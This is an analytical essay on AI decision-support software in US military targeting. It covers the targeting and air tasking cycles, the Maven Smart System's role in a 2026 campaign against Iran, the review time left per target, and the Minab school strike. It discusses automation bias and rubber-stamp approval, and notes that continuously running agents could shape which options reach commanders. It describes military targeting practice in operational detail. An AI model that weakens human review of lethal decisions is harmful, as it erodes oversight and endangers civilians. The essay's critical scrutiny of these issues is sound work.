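# AI decision support in military command and its effect on the pace of war

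## What decision-support software does in a headquarters, and what sets the pace

AI decision support in military command is software that helps officers decide what to attack, with what, and in what order. It collects reports and images, picks out possible targets, ranks them, pairs them with weapons and drafts plans. A person approves the result before anyone acts on it. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have used such systems in war, and China is experimenting with its own. Advocates' main argument is speed. Critics ask how staff can properly check targets that come through faster than they can think about them, and who is responsible when a strike goes wrong. Judging these arguments requires knowing how a headquarters works without AI and which steps take the most time.

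### Command and control, and the path of one target

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. The commander of a large force relies on a staff. In a US joint headquarters, one directorate handles intelligence, another runs current operations, others look after supplies and long-range plans, and military lawyers advise on the law of war. The staff spend much of their day passing information to one another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, report that at nearly every command they visited, somebody joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system.

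The most important work here is the targeting cycle, or kill chain, which consists of finding, checking, ranking, assigning, approving, striking and assessing targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, divides it into six phases. Suppose a satellite image shows trucks backing up to a warehouse outside a town, and an analyst suspects that the enemy stores rockets there.

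In phase one, before anyone sees the image, the commander sets objectives, such as stopping rocket fire on a port. In phase two, target development, the analyst opens an electronic folder under a unique identifier and records what the warehouse does, how it fits into the enemy's rocket supply and what stands around it. The commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet the file, though the manual advises against vetting every target because that would swamp them. A board then validates the warehouse by checking it against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when troops may use force). Staff also consult the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. If the warehouse passes, it joins the list of valid targets, and an air, land or sea commander nominates it for attack in a given period.

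In phase three, specialists work out which weapon, and how many, would do the required damage, which the manual calls weaponeering. They also estimate the harm to civilians nearby. In phase four, the commander approves the ranked list and planners assign aircraft, munitions and support. In phase five, crews from the unit that gets the order plan the flight, confirm that the warehouse is still a valid target, and strike. In phase six, damage assessment, analysts ask whether the bomb hit, whether the warehouse still works as a rocket store, who else the strike hurt, and whether to strike again.

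Suppose that a truck carrying a launcher drives out of the warehouse the evening before the strike. No attack on the launcher has been scheduled, so staff use a compressed sequence that American officers call find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They detect the launcher, pin down its position and identity, keep watching it, choose and approve a way to hit it, hit it, and look at the result. The checks are the same in principle, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that staff may know such a target in less detail when they attack it.

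### How a target gets its rank

A target's importance depends on what the commander is trying to do. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) states as a basic tenet that any target, even a crucial part of an enemy system, matters only as far as it enables enemy actions that the commander must affect. A warehouse full of rockets ranks high if the aim is to protect the port, but it may not rank at all if the aim is to open a road fifty miles away.

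Analysts judge how critical and how vulnerable a target is. Criticality covers the target's value to the enemy, how long a disruption takes to be felt at the front, how quickly the enemy could repair or replace the target, and how much it produces. A factory whose shells take three months to reach the guns is a poor target in a two-week campaign, however large it is. Vulnerability depends on factors such as spare capacity, stored reserves, dispersion, mobility and defences. American officers also distinguish a high-value target, which the enemy commander needs for his plan, from a high-payoff target, whose loss would most help the American plan.

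The nominations go into a single ranked list. It usually holds more targets than the force can strike, so staff draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out. The line is an estimate and doesn't guarantee that a target above it will be struck or that one below it won't be. The targets also depend on each other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target can make strikes on a whole set ineffective, as when the enemy reroutes supplies through the depot that was dropped from the list.

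Headquarters handle planned and unplanned targets separately. Planned targets are either scheduled for a set time or "on call", with the attack prepared and the time left open. Unplanned targets include objects nobody expected and known targets that were left off the target list but have since become urgent. Only forces that are still free or can be diverted are available to attack them. The commander may declare certain kinds of target time-sensitive in advance, which gives them priority for those forces.

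A ranking program can order a thousand buildings by any score its designers choose, but the score has military meaning only if it reflects the commander's aims. The U.S. Air Force dismissively calls targeting that has lost this connection "target servicing", in which a staff simply matches available weapons to available targets. Software that produces targets with little effort makes it easier for a staff to make this mistake.

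### The software and its six functions

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. Early ones used decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions that a system must perform to count as a modern military decision-support system.

The system takes in data such as images, sensor readings, intelligence reports, supply records and social media, and keeps a constantly updated store of knowledge. It uses that store to generate information suited to each user. An air defender, for example, sees approaching aircraft and the units able to intercept them, while a supply officer sees which batteries are about to run out of shells. Users can build their own displays and reports and rearrange the order of work. The system automates steps that follow a decision,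 such as writing an order in the proper format and sending it. It shares the store with other headquarters and allies, showing each only what it is allowed to see. It also connects to older military systems, so that nobody has to retype coordinates from one screen into another.

Only the second of these functions resembles advice. The others mostly move data between people and systems, which accounts for a good part of the benefit. If a new report puts the warehouse on the no-strike list while a planner is working from yesterday's spreadsheet, the planner may send aircraft against a protected building. A single shared record removes that danger but creates another, because users tend to trust what appears on the screen. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of an officer who makes a decision using expired weather data that has passed from machine to machine, without knowing whether a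 forecaster ever looked at it.

A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets itself. The American Patriot and Aegis air defences have been able to do that since the 1980s. Once operators switch on the automatic mode, they engage incoming missiles and aircraft without further approval. Wood and colleagues treat the two kinds of system separately and argue that objections to one will not always apply to the other. But the difference can be small. In the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, a person's approval sets off the automatic transfer of target data and firing orders to the artillery. When software does nearly everything before and after the approval, a single human step separates the system from an autonomous weapon. The value of that step depends on how much time and information the person has.

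### Boyd's loop, and two meanings of fast

The usual argument for speed comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who described combat as a loop of four activities. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by fitting the observations into a picture of the situation, decides, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the loop starts again. Boyd claimed that the side that completes the loop faster tends to win, because it makes its next move while the opponent is still responding to the last one. The opponent's decisions then fit a situation that no longer exists, and it falls further behind with each loop. Decision-support software is meant to help with the first three activities. It merges raw data for observing and orienting, and it generates and ranks courses of action (complete plans for a given problem) for deciding.

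Tempo is the rate at which a force decides and acts relative to its opponent. If both sides install similar software and halve their decision times, neither gains tempo, and each has less time to think.

Boyd's loop also depends on feedback. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that it may take days, weeks or months to learn whether strikes have had their intended effect, and they counsel patience. A force that picks new targets every hour but learns the results a week later has not gone round the loop any faster, because it is choosing targets before it has observed the effects of its earlier strikes. If a side has misread the situation, speed only lets it act on the mistake sooner.

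A headquarters can get faster by lowering its latency, which is the time from detecting something to acting on it, or by raising its throughput, which is the number of targets or decisions it handles in a given time. A car factory may take two days to build each car and still turn out a thousand a day, because it works on many cars at once.

American air planning has high throughput but poor latency. Its core document is the air tasking order, which sets out what every aircraft will do over a 24-hour period. Each order takes 72 hours to plan, but a new one comes out every day because at least five are in progress at any time: one at the stage of setting objectives, one in detailed planning, one in production, one being flown and one under assessment. The cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets.

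Newly found targets go through a separate process, which is faster but can handle only a few targets at a time. The U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle* calls it a "misperception" that air strikes always need 72 to 96 hours' notice, since aircraft can hit a target within minutes of the information arriving. But commanders hold back only a small number of aircraft for such work, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out. Urgent targets that are too numerous for those aircraft may have to wait for the slower process. One of the two authors watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that were already on file and had suddenly become urgent.

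Software can increase the number of targets a headquarters processes without shortening the time each one waits, or the reverse. If it halves the staff work per target but deadlines stay the same, the headquarters processes more targets and each one waits as long as before. Higher throughput also leaves the approving officer less time per target. An officer who rules on 100 targets in a ten-hour shift has six minutes for each, and doubling the number of targets cuts that to three.

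### The bottleneck in the 72-hour cycle

The air tasking cycle is useful for testing claims about speed because its timeline is documented. The timeline goes back to the Vietnam War, and the Air Force reaffirmed it in a June 2024 manual. The hours below count down to the start of the flying day.

| Stage | Hours before flying | Length | Product | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | 12 h | Directive for the day's air operations | Not examined in the CSET study |
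| 2. Target development and nomination | 60–36 | 24 h | Ranked target list | Replace scattered spreadsheets and slides with one record |
| 3. Weaponeering and allocation | 48–18 | 30 h | Master attack plan | Gather data for weaponeers; compute the schedule |
| 4. Order production | 18–12 | 6 h | Air tasking order and supporting instructions | Write the documents |
| Preparation by flying units | 12–0 | 12 h | Crews' mission plans | Not examined in the CSET study |

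The flying day follows as stage five, and assessment, stage six, runs during and after it.

The largest gain is in allocation, the second half of stage three. Planners must fit targets, weapons, aircraft, crews, escorts and refuelling tankers into one timetable, and a late change to one mission forces changes to others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare this to the problem that parcel companies solve every day with scheduling algorithms. They expect software to produce a draft in minutes and the whole step, with human review, to take a few hours. It now takes 12 to 18 hours, a figure they take from *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*, a 2005 thesis by three Air Force majors, Conner, Lambertson and Roberson. Producing the orders would take only as long as officers need to read and approve them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can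 do weaponeering reliably, and would leave it to experienced people and give them better data.

According to the CSET study, software could accelerate steps that take up 60 of the cycle's 72 hours. That figure adds up the lengths of stages two, three and four, so it double-counts the 12 hours when stages two and three run side by side. Together, the three stages run from 60 hours to 12 hours before flying, which is 48 hours. The other 24 hours, half at each end of the cycle, would stay the same.

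The general rule is simple. Let *s* be the share of the total time that nothing can shorten, and suppose that software makes everything else *k* times faster. The new total is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of the old one, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

However large *k* becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds 1/*s*, a rule computer engineers call Amdahl's law. In the air tasking cycle, *s* is 24/72, or one third, so the cycle can run at most three times as fast.

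| Speed-up of the 48 software-assisted hours | Total cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 48 h | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 28.8 h | 2.5 times |
| 100 times | 24.5 h | 2.9 times |
| No time at all | 24 h | 3 times |

Going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster saves only about four hours. If the figure of 60 hours had been right, the ceiling on the speedup of the whole cycle would have been six instead of three. Even three is probably too high. If allocation takes 12 to 18 of the 30 hours in stage three, weaponeering takes the other 12 to 18. If people keep doing the weaponeering at their present pace, the cycle cannot fall below 36 to 42 hours, which lowers the ceiling to about two. The ceiling would rise again if software also helped commanders draft their guidance or crews plan their flights.

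The two American sources disagree about why the cycle is so long. The U.S. Air Force attributes it to "the tyranny of time and distance", because crews and aircraft need notice to prepare and then travel the distance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco blame complicated planning and poor tools. The middle 48 hours consist of staff work, which supports their explanation, while the last 12 hours support the Air Force's. Strikes that arrive within minutes are also consistent with the Air Force's explanation, since they rely on aircraft that are already armed and crewed.

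Even staff work may be hard to speed up. A scheduling program can assign two aircraft to a target in a second, but if it has no record of whether the two available pilots are qualified on the missile, someone has to call the squadron and ask. Such facts are kept in local spreadsheets and notebooks, and according to the CSET paper, getting access to them is a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

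Speeding up one process can also move the bottleneck elsewhere. Conner and colleagues took their method from factory management, where a constraint is the one step whose improvement speeds up the whole process. Improvements elsewhere pile up work in front of it. Artillery units that find and fire at targets faster will use up their ammunition sooner, and their rate of fire will then depend on trucks and on supply reports that are reputed to be incomplete.

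Faster software also puts pressure on the time given to human judgement. In the present cycle, the fixed steps take a third of the time. Once software has made the rest ten times faster, they take five sixths of it, and anyone who wants more speed will look there next, most obviously at the hours people spend weighing, checking and approving. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this pressure among the risks of the systems they recommend, since leaders who see information move quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time a hard judgement still needs.

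People who use a machine's advice can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the advice without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is better than one's own judgement.

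## The Maven Smart System and the 2026 air campaign against Iran

The Maven Smart System began as an aid for watching drone video. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more than analysts could view, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Satellites added to the backlog. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review the pictures its satellites take in a day. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017 to use machine learning for the first review.

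The project sent its first product to the Middle East that December, a program that picked out objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place and built the Maven Smart System, a full command-and-control platform, around the image recognition. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test went rather badly, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. American forces also used Maven during the Kabul airlift of 2021 and to pass target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

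Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, for the last two figures. Mazol linked the latest growth to the war with Iran. But Palantir says the number of users had already been doubling every six months for over two years. At that rate, 50,000 users in January would have grown to about 126,000 by September even without the war.

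Many of these users have nothing to do with choosing targets. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and Marines now file routine situation reports through it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the newer uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it its own budget line and steadier funding.

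### One target's path through the system

In the earlier example of a truck carrying a rocket launcher out of a warehouse, a drone films it, and the video enters Maven alongside satellite pictures, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Staff used to assemble such material by hand. A few months after the attacks of September 2001, Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who later became Project Maven's founding director, was working in Afghanistan with Google Earth, Microsoft Office and Excel tables of al-Qaeda targets, according to Lawfare. Cukor has said that analysts then spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

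A computer-vision model then searches the video for objects it has learned to recognise. People may need to give a single model 10,000 correctly labelled images to train it. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, notes that the developers cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for use in Ukraine. When the model finds a match, a yellow box appears around the truck on the user's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.

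The truck is now one item on a map that may hold thousands. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how users can ask the system to list items of a given kind, such as missile batteries, radar stations or communications nodes, and rank them by strategic importance.

A program called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes which aircraft, battery or ship should attack the truck and with what munition. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. These are easier to compute than how far the blast would reach into the flats next door.

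After an officer approves a strike, Maven sends the order to the unit that will carry it out. The same screen then shows video of the result. Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand.

The time saving is most plausible for the launcher, which may be gone in half an hour. Egozi's *AI-Powered Target Bank Warfare* cites unnamed defence sources who said that American forces used Maven against such "pop-up" targets in Iran. The gain is less clear for the warehouse the launcher left behind. A recognition model can find a warehouse in an image, but the building's outline doesn't show what is inside, so somebody still has to establish that from other evidence.

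### What language models added

Image recognition automated the search for objects. Much of the remaining work on a target is reading and writing, and large language models (AI models trained on text) can do a good deal of it. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, onto classified networks. Claude powered Maven's language functions until a dispute over limits on its use led the Pentagon to look for other suppliers.

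The models let an analyst query the data in ordinary English. They also look for patterns across thousands of separate detections, such as a launcher returning to the same shed every few days, which a person watching one video feed could easily miss. Pentagon officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. Manson, who covers the subject for Bloomberg, told NPR that Claude can help with every step before sign-off on a target, including drafting courses of action and pairing weapons with targets. Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role* reproduces the interview.

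Manson is also the source of the most quoted figures on Maven's speed. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and has run much of the project, told Manson that computer vision raised American capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. Sources differ on what the 5,000 means. GZERO Media (2026) says Maven can "process" that many targets, while *Point, click, destroy* says the Americans can "identify and hit" them, and Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* also refers to hitting them. American forces have not come near 5,000 strikes a day in Iran. The figure makes more sense as the number of targets they could handle the staff work for if there were enough aircraft and weapons to attack them all.

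Even that is well below what Maven can produce. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the agency's director, said in March 2026 that the software can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, it would generate 24,000 in a full day.

In June 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, launched a further layer called Agent Network. Its agents are programs built on AI models that carry out a task over many steps without a person prompting each one. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

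Until now, language models mostly analyzed information only when an analyst prompted them. Agents that run continuously also determine which developments reach the commander. A commander can reject a bad option on the screen, but cannot easily tell when a good one has been left out.

Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports two doubts about the plan. One comes from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues from complexity theory that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, or fragment of text, that it handles. If a task needs more operations than that, the model cannot compute the answer and will make one up. This does limit a model doing a hard calculation unaided, but it matters less for Agent Network, whose advertised job is mostly reading and summarising,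 and agents can pass a scheduling problem to an ordinary program.

The other, more practical doubt concerns oversight. Many Pentagon offices are now building their own agents, and a defence intelligence security official told the outlet that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. That is hard to reconcile with the close oversight the department promised in its announcement.

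### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven, that it let 20 people do the work of 2,000, comes from CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study of the XVIII Airborne Corps. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the corps' targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the American time-critical targeting cell during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

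The two organisations did somewhat different jobs. The 2003 cell handled urgent targets during a war, while the corps was rehearsing, mainly with artillery and missiles, in exercises that started as basic simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. Scarlet Dragon covered the full sequence, including filtering the candidates down to lawful targets, but there were no civilians living near the targets and no enemy jamming the drones or putting out decoys. Planning artillery fire is also much simpler than planning air strikes, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, because nobody has to arrange tankers, escorts and crews.

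The figure of twenty covers only the targeting cell, not the people who label training images, maintain the 179 data feeds and write the software. A fair comparison would count such people on both sides and allow for two decades of improvements in drones and data links, which the corps would have had even without AI.

Cukor's figures allow a rough check of the claimed hundredfold saving. If analysts really spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, software that made the gathering instantaneous would leave 3 per cent of the work, so one person could do the work of about 33. That is a large gain, but only a third of the one claimed. The rest would have to come from automating the analysis itself, from an easier task or from a different way of counting staff. Cukor was speaking loosely, so the calculation is weak evidence, but it suggests that merging the data cannot account for the whole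 saving.

The result still has some value. A large cut in staff is quite believable, since the older process had people copying coordinates between systems. But the comparison cannot establish that 20 people checked each target as well as 2,000 had. Suppose that each cell works in two equal shifts and handles 1,000 targets a day. The large cell can spend 24 hours of staff time on each target and the small one about 14 minutes. Any work from the lost hours that the software does not take over is left undone.

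### How often the software is right

The oldest accuracy figure is from December 2017. A week after combat trials began, the first Maven algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building about 80 per cent of the time, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. Bloomberg published these figures, and Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* repeats them. They are now out of date because the models have changed. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven's performance has improved dramatically, but it gives no newer recognition rate. The drop in snow is probably still relevant, because a model does worst where the scene differs from its training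 images, and a new war tends to produce such scenes.

Even if updated, the 60 per cent figure would give only the share of tanks that the software finds. A commander also needs to know how often a yellow box contains a tank, which depends on how many other vehicles are in the area. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in an area are tanks. Software that finds 60 per cent of the tanks marks 60 of them. If it also mistakes 1 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles for tanks, it marks 99 of those too, and 62 per cent of the 159 boxes are wrong.

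The analyst who confirms the label is therefore essential, at least while error rates are close to these. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up targeting decisions without loss of rigour, because checking a label is quick and simple. But Manson reports that one Army artillery targeter, who was sceptical of the system at first, was won over and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. One soldier's account can't show how common this habit is, but CSIS offers no measurement of rigour, and an analyst can easily click "accept" without checking the label.

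### Strikes in Iran, counted day by day

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Officials have released running totals of targets struck, which give an approximate daily rate.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 4 | About 1,000 | 333 |
| Days 5 to 38 | About 11,000 | 324 |
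| All 38 days | More than 13,000 | 342 |

The first-day count comes from CSIS, the four-day total of over 2,000 from Pentagon officials via UA.News, and the 38-day total from the White House, which published it on 8 April. The middle rows are differences between these totals. Because each total is given as "more than" a round number, the daily rates could be off by a few dozen. Even so, the force struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and then a little over 300 a day for more than five weeks.

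Published accounts describe the first 1,000 targets in at least three ways. CSIS says the United States *struck* them with Maven's help. Tom's Hardware, citing the trade outlet SpaceNews, says Maven enabled the *processing* of 1,000 targets. War on the Rocks, quoted in DeCamp (2026), wrote that Central Command used Claude through Maven to *generate and prioritise* roughly 1,000. All three could be true only if staff rejected almost none of the software's proposals and the force then struck everything that was left. It is much more likely that a single count of strikes was repeated in less precise terms. The number of targets Maven proposed that day, and the number officers rejected, would be much better evidence of human control than the number of strikes.

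The comparison with Iraq is also uncertain. *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, an article in The Verge, puts the first day in Iran at nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack of 2003. War on the Rocks reports that the tempo more than doubled. NPR's introduction to its interview with Manson, as shown by Stealth Edit Watch, also says nearly double, but credits the thousand targets to the United States and Israel together. If that is right, the American share was smaller. The comparison also assumes that both campaigns counted targets the same way, though a base with ten buildings can be counted as one target or ten.

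If the ratio of about two is right, the Americans struck some 500 targets a day at the start of the 2003 war, fourteen years before Project Maven existed. That is hard to reconcile with the CSIS claim that 1,000 was a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system, or with the official who told Manson that the old limit was under 100. Perhaps those two figures cover only targets that analysts find in fresh imagery and push through in a day, not strikes planned beforehand. For the opening of an air war as a whole, the pace has roughly doubled since 2003, and part of that increase comes from 23 years of progress in things other than AI.

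### Eighty-six seconds

The time available to review each target depends on how many teams work in parallel. At 1,000 targets a day, a headquarters that reviewed them one at a time would have about 86 seconds for each. Critics of fast targeting often make this kind of calculation. If 20 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each target would get about 29 minutes. The figure of 20 teams is an assumption used only for illustration.

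| Targets per day | One every | Time for each with 20 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (average in Iran) | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 (capacity reported by Manson) | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |

Preparing targets early leaves more time for the others. Staff can develop, vet and validate a fixed target months before a war, and on the day of the strike they need only confirm that nothing has changed. If 800 of the first 1,000 targets had been prepared this way and each confirmation took five minutes, the 20 teams would have had more than two hours for each of the other 200.

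The danger then is that a reviewer will confirm a target whose file looks complete but is old and wrong, as the file apparently was for the school in Minab that an American missile hit on the first day. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, told a newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality", Klare reports. If the reviewer sees only the system's own summary, that could happen as easily with 29 minutes per target as with 86 seconds.

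### How much of the pace came from AI

American commanders give AI a good share of the credit for the campaign's pace. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said during the campaign that AI tools sift huge amounts of data in seconds and help leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. Stanley said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Both said only that AI helped. Manson was more cautious about the first thousand strikes, acknowledging in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI".

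The daily counts support that caution, because they indicate that something other than the software limited the pace. If software had set the pace, it should have held steady or risen as operators gained practice, but it fell by two thirds after the first day. According to the official, Maven could have handled 5,000 targets a day, and the average in Iran was 7 per cent of that.

Prior planning explains the opening day well. Any strike that went through the 72-hour air tasking cycle for 28 February was in preparation by the 25th. It also seems that planners could have drawn up the target list in peacetime. The White House total of 13,000 includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in the industrial base, which together make up about 38 per cent. Factories are fixed and few headquarters can relocate overnight, although some air-defence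 units are mobile.

Limits on aircraft and munitions probably explain the drop afterwards. A force can mass its bombers, ships and missiles for a large opening attack, but then crews need rest, aircraft need maintenance and ships have to reload. A steady rate of a little over 300 a day for five weeks is roughly what one would expect from a fleet flying as often as it could sustain, but it would also fit a campaign running short of targets worth hitting. The totals alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

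The effect of AI is more likely to show in the later weeks of the campaign than on the first day, which gets most of the attention. As prepared target lists run down and the enemy moves what is left, staff have to find new targets, check which old ones need another strike and revise the plan every day. Maven is built for this work. Without it, the rate might have fallen to 100 or 200 a day, or the Americans might have sustained it with several times the staff. The published totals sort targets by type, which isn't enough to tell. That would require knowing when each target's file was opened and whether a person or a program first proposed the target.

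From the evidence, I think AI had a small effect on the first day and a larger but unmeasured effect on the later weeks.

### The length of the war and the stock of weapons

American officials also argue that speed brought a military advantage. In Klare's summary of their case, Maven let them choose and re-choose targets so quickly that Iran could not rebuild what it had lost. The reasoning is sound, because if engineers need a week to repair a radar and the attacker notices within a day, the radar stays out of action.

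Faster targeting may have shortened the war, but nobody has shown that it did. The figure of 13,000 targets struck measures effort and doesn't show how much of Iran's force survived. A war ends when governments decide to stop, which may have little to do with how many radars still work. There is also no slower campaign against Iran to compare with this one.

Speed could also work against a long campaign by using up missile stocks sooner. In September 2026, Stanley asked whether American supply chains could sustain a rate of 13,000 targets in 38 days for months or years. Stanley said the Pentagon has tended to underestimate how long wars last and now has to prepare for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days. At the rate of the Iran campaign, 90 days would mean about 31,000 targets and 180 days about 62,000, each requiring at least one weapon.

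According to Stanley's remarks in ExecutiveGov, the war also showed that the Pentagon needed a clearer view of its munitions stocks. The military had this gap even though it could track a truck through 179 data feeds. Partly for this reason, Maven's users are now extending it to cover supply data. Better records would not increase the number of missiles, but they would help commanders decide which to save and where to send the rest.

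AI's need for computing power is a further limit. Mazol calls computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, because the military can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The military has asked Congress to fund secure data centres of its own.

### Fifteen hundred targets a day in Europe

The US Army expects a war with Russia to demand much more than the war in Iran did. At a conference in Wiesbaden in December 2026, Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands the Army's long-range fires headquarters in Europe, repeated a figure of 1,500 targets a day. He said the entire convention centre could not hold enough analysts to handle that many. DeCamp cites the newspaper Stars and Stripes for his remarks.

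Carpenter had stated the requirement more exactly in a February press call, transcribed in *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026). The headquarters must be able to "develop, maintain custody, and pass" at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours. Maintaining custody means tracking a target without losing it or confusing it with another, and passing it means handing it to the unit best able to attack it. In the same 24 hours, the force must also stop between 600 and 1,200 incoming missiles and attack drones. The requirement for 1,500 targets a day, which is more than four times the average in Iran, applies to the staff and its software. The number of targets struck would depend on the weapons available.

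The figure of 1,500 targets a day is also partly a choice. Carpenter said it should let the Army dominate an enemy and not merely match one, according to Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026). Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, the headquarters' deputy commander, called 1,500 a day "beyond the human scope" and concluded that the answer is AI and automation. His conclusion follows if one accepts the number, but an army that aimed for 500 a day might reach a different one.

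In Dynamic Front, the exercise that prompted these remarks, staffs from 23 NATO countries connected six national networks in a sixth of the time that earlier exercises had needed. AI had little to do with this gain, which the officers attributed to months of rehearsal. Carpenter told the reporters that there is "no magic powder" for getting different countries' systems to work together.

Pickler's team is nevertheless developing its own software to find, develop, attack and assess 1,500 targets a day, and intends to fully automate many of the steps for the 2027 exercise. Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war in Ukraine at CSIS, told Military Times that for now nobody is talking about handing the decisions themselves to AI. At 1,500 targets a day, with 20 teams working around the clock, each team would have 19 minutes per target.

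## The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the Iran campaign, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so outsiders know about the cause mainly from satellite images and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Those officials disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike.

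### From naval compound to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The New York Times (2026) also found from the images that the watchtowers near the building were gone, a sports field covered part of the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that the school had its own website and had been online for years.

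An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in a digital tool. But the tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached a commander. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating its entry, according to a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

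The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The Pentagon planned to replace it with an AI-assisted system called MARS, which was running about a year late in 2024, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late*. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both, had long paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iranian missiles, China and North Korea, so an entry for one naval building could easily stay wrong for years.

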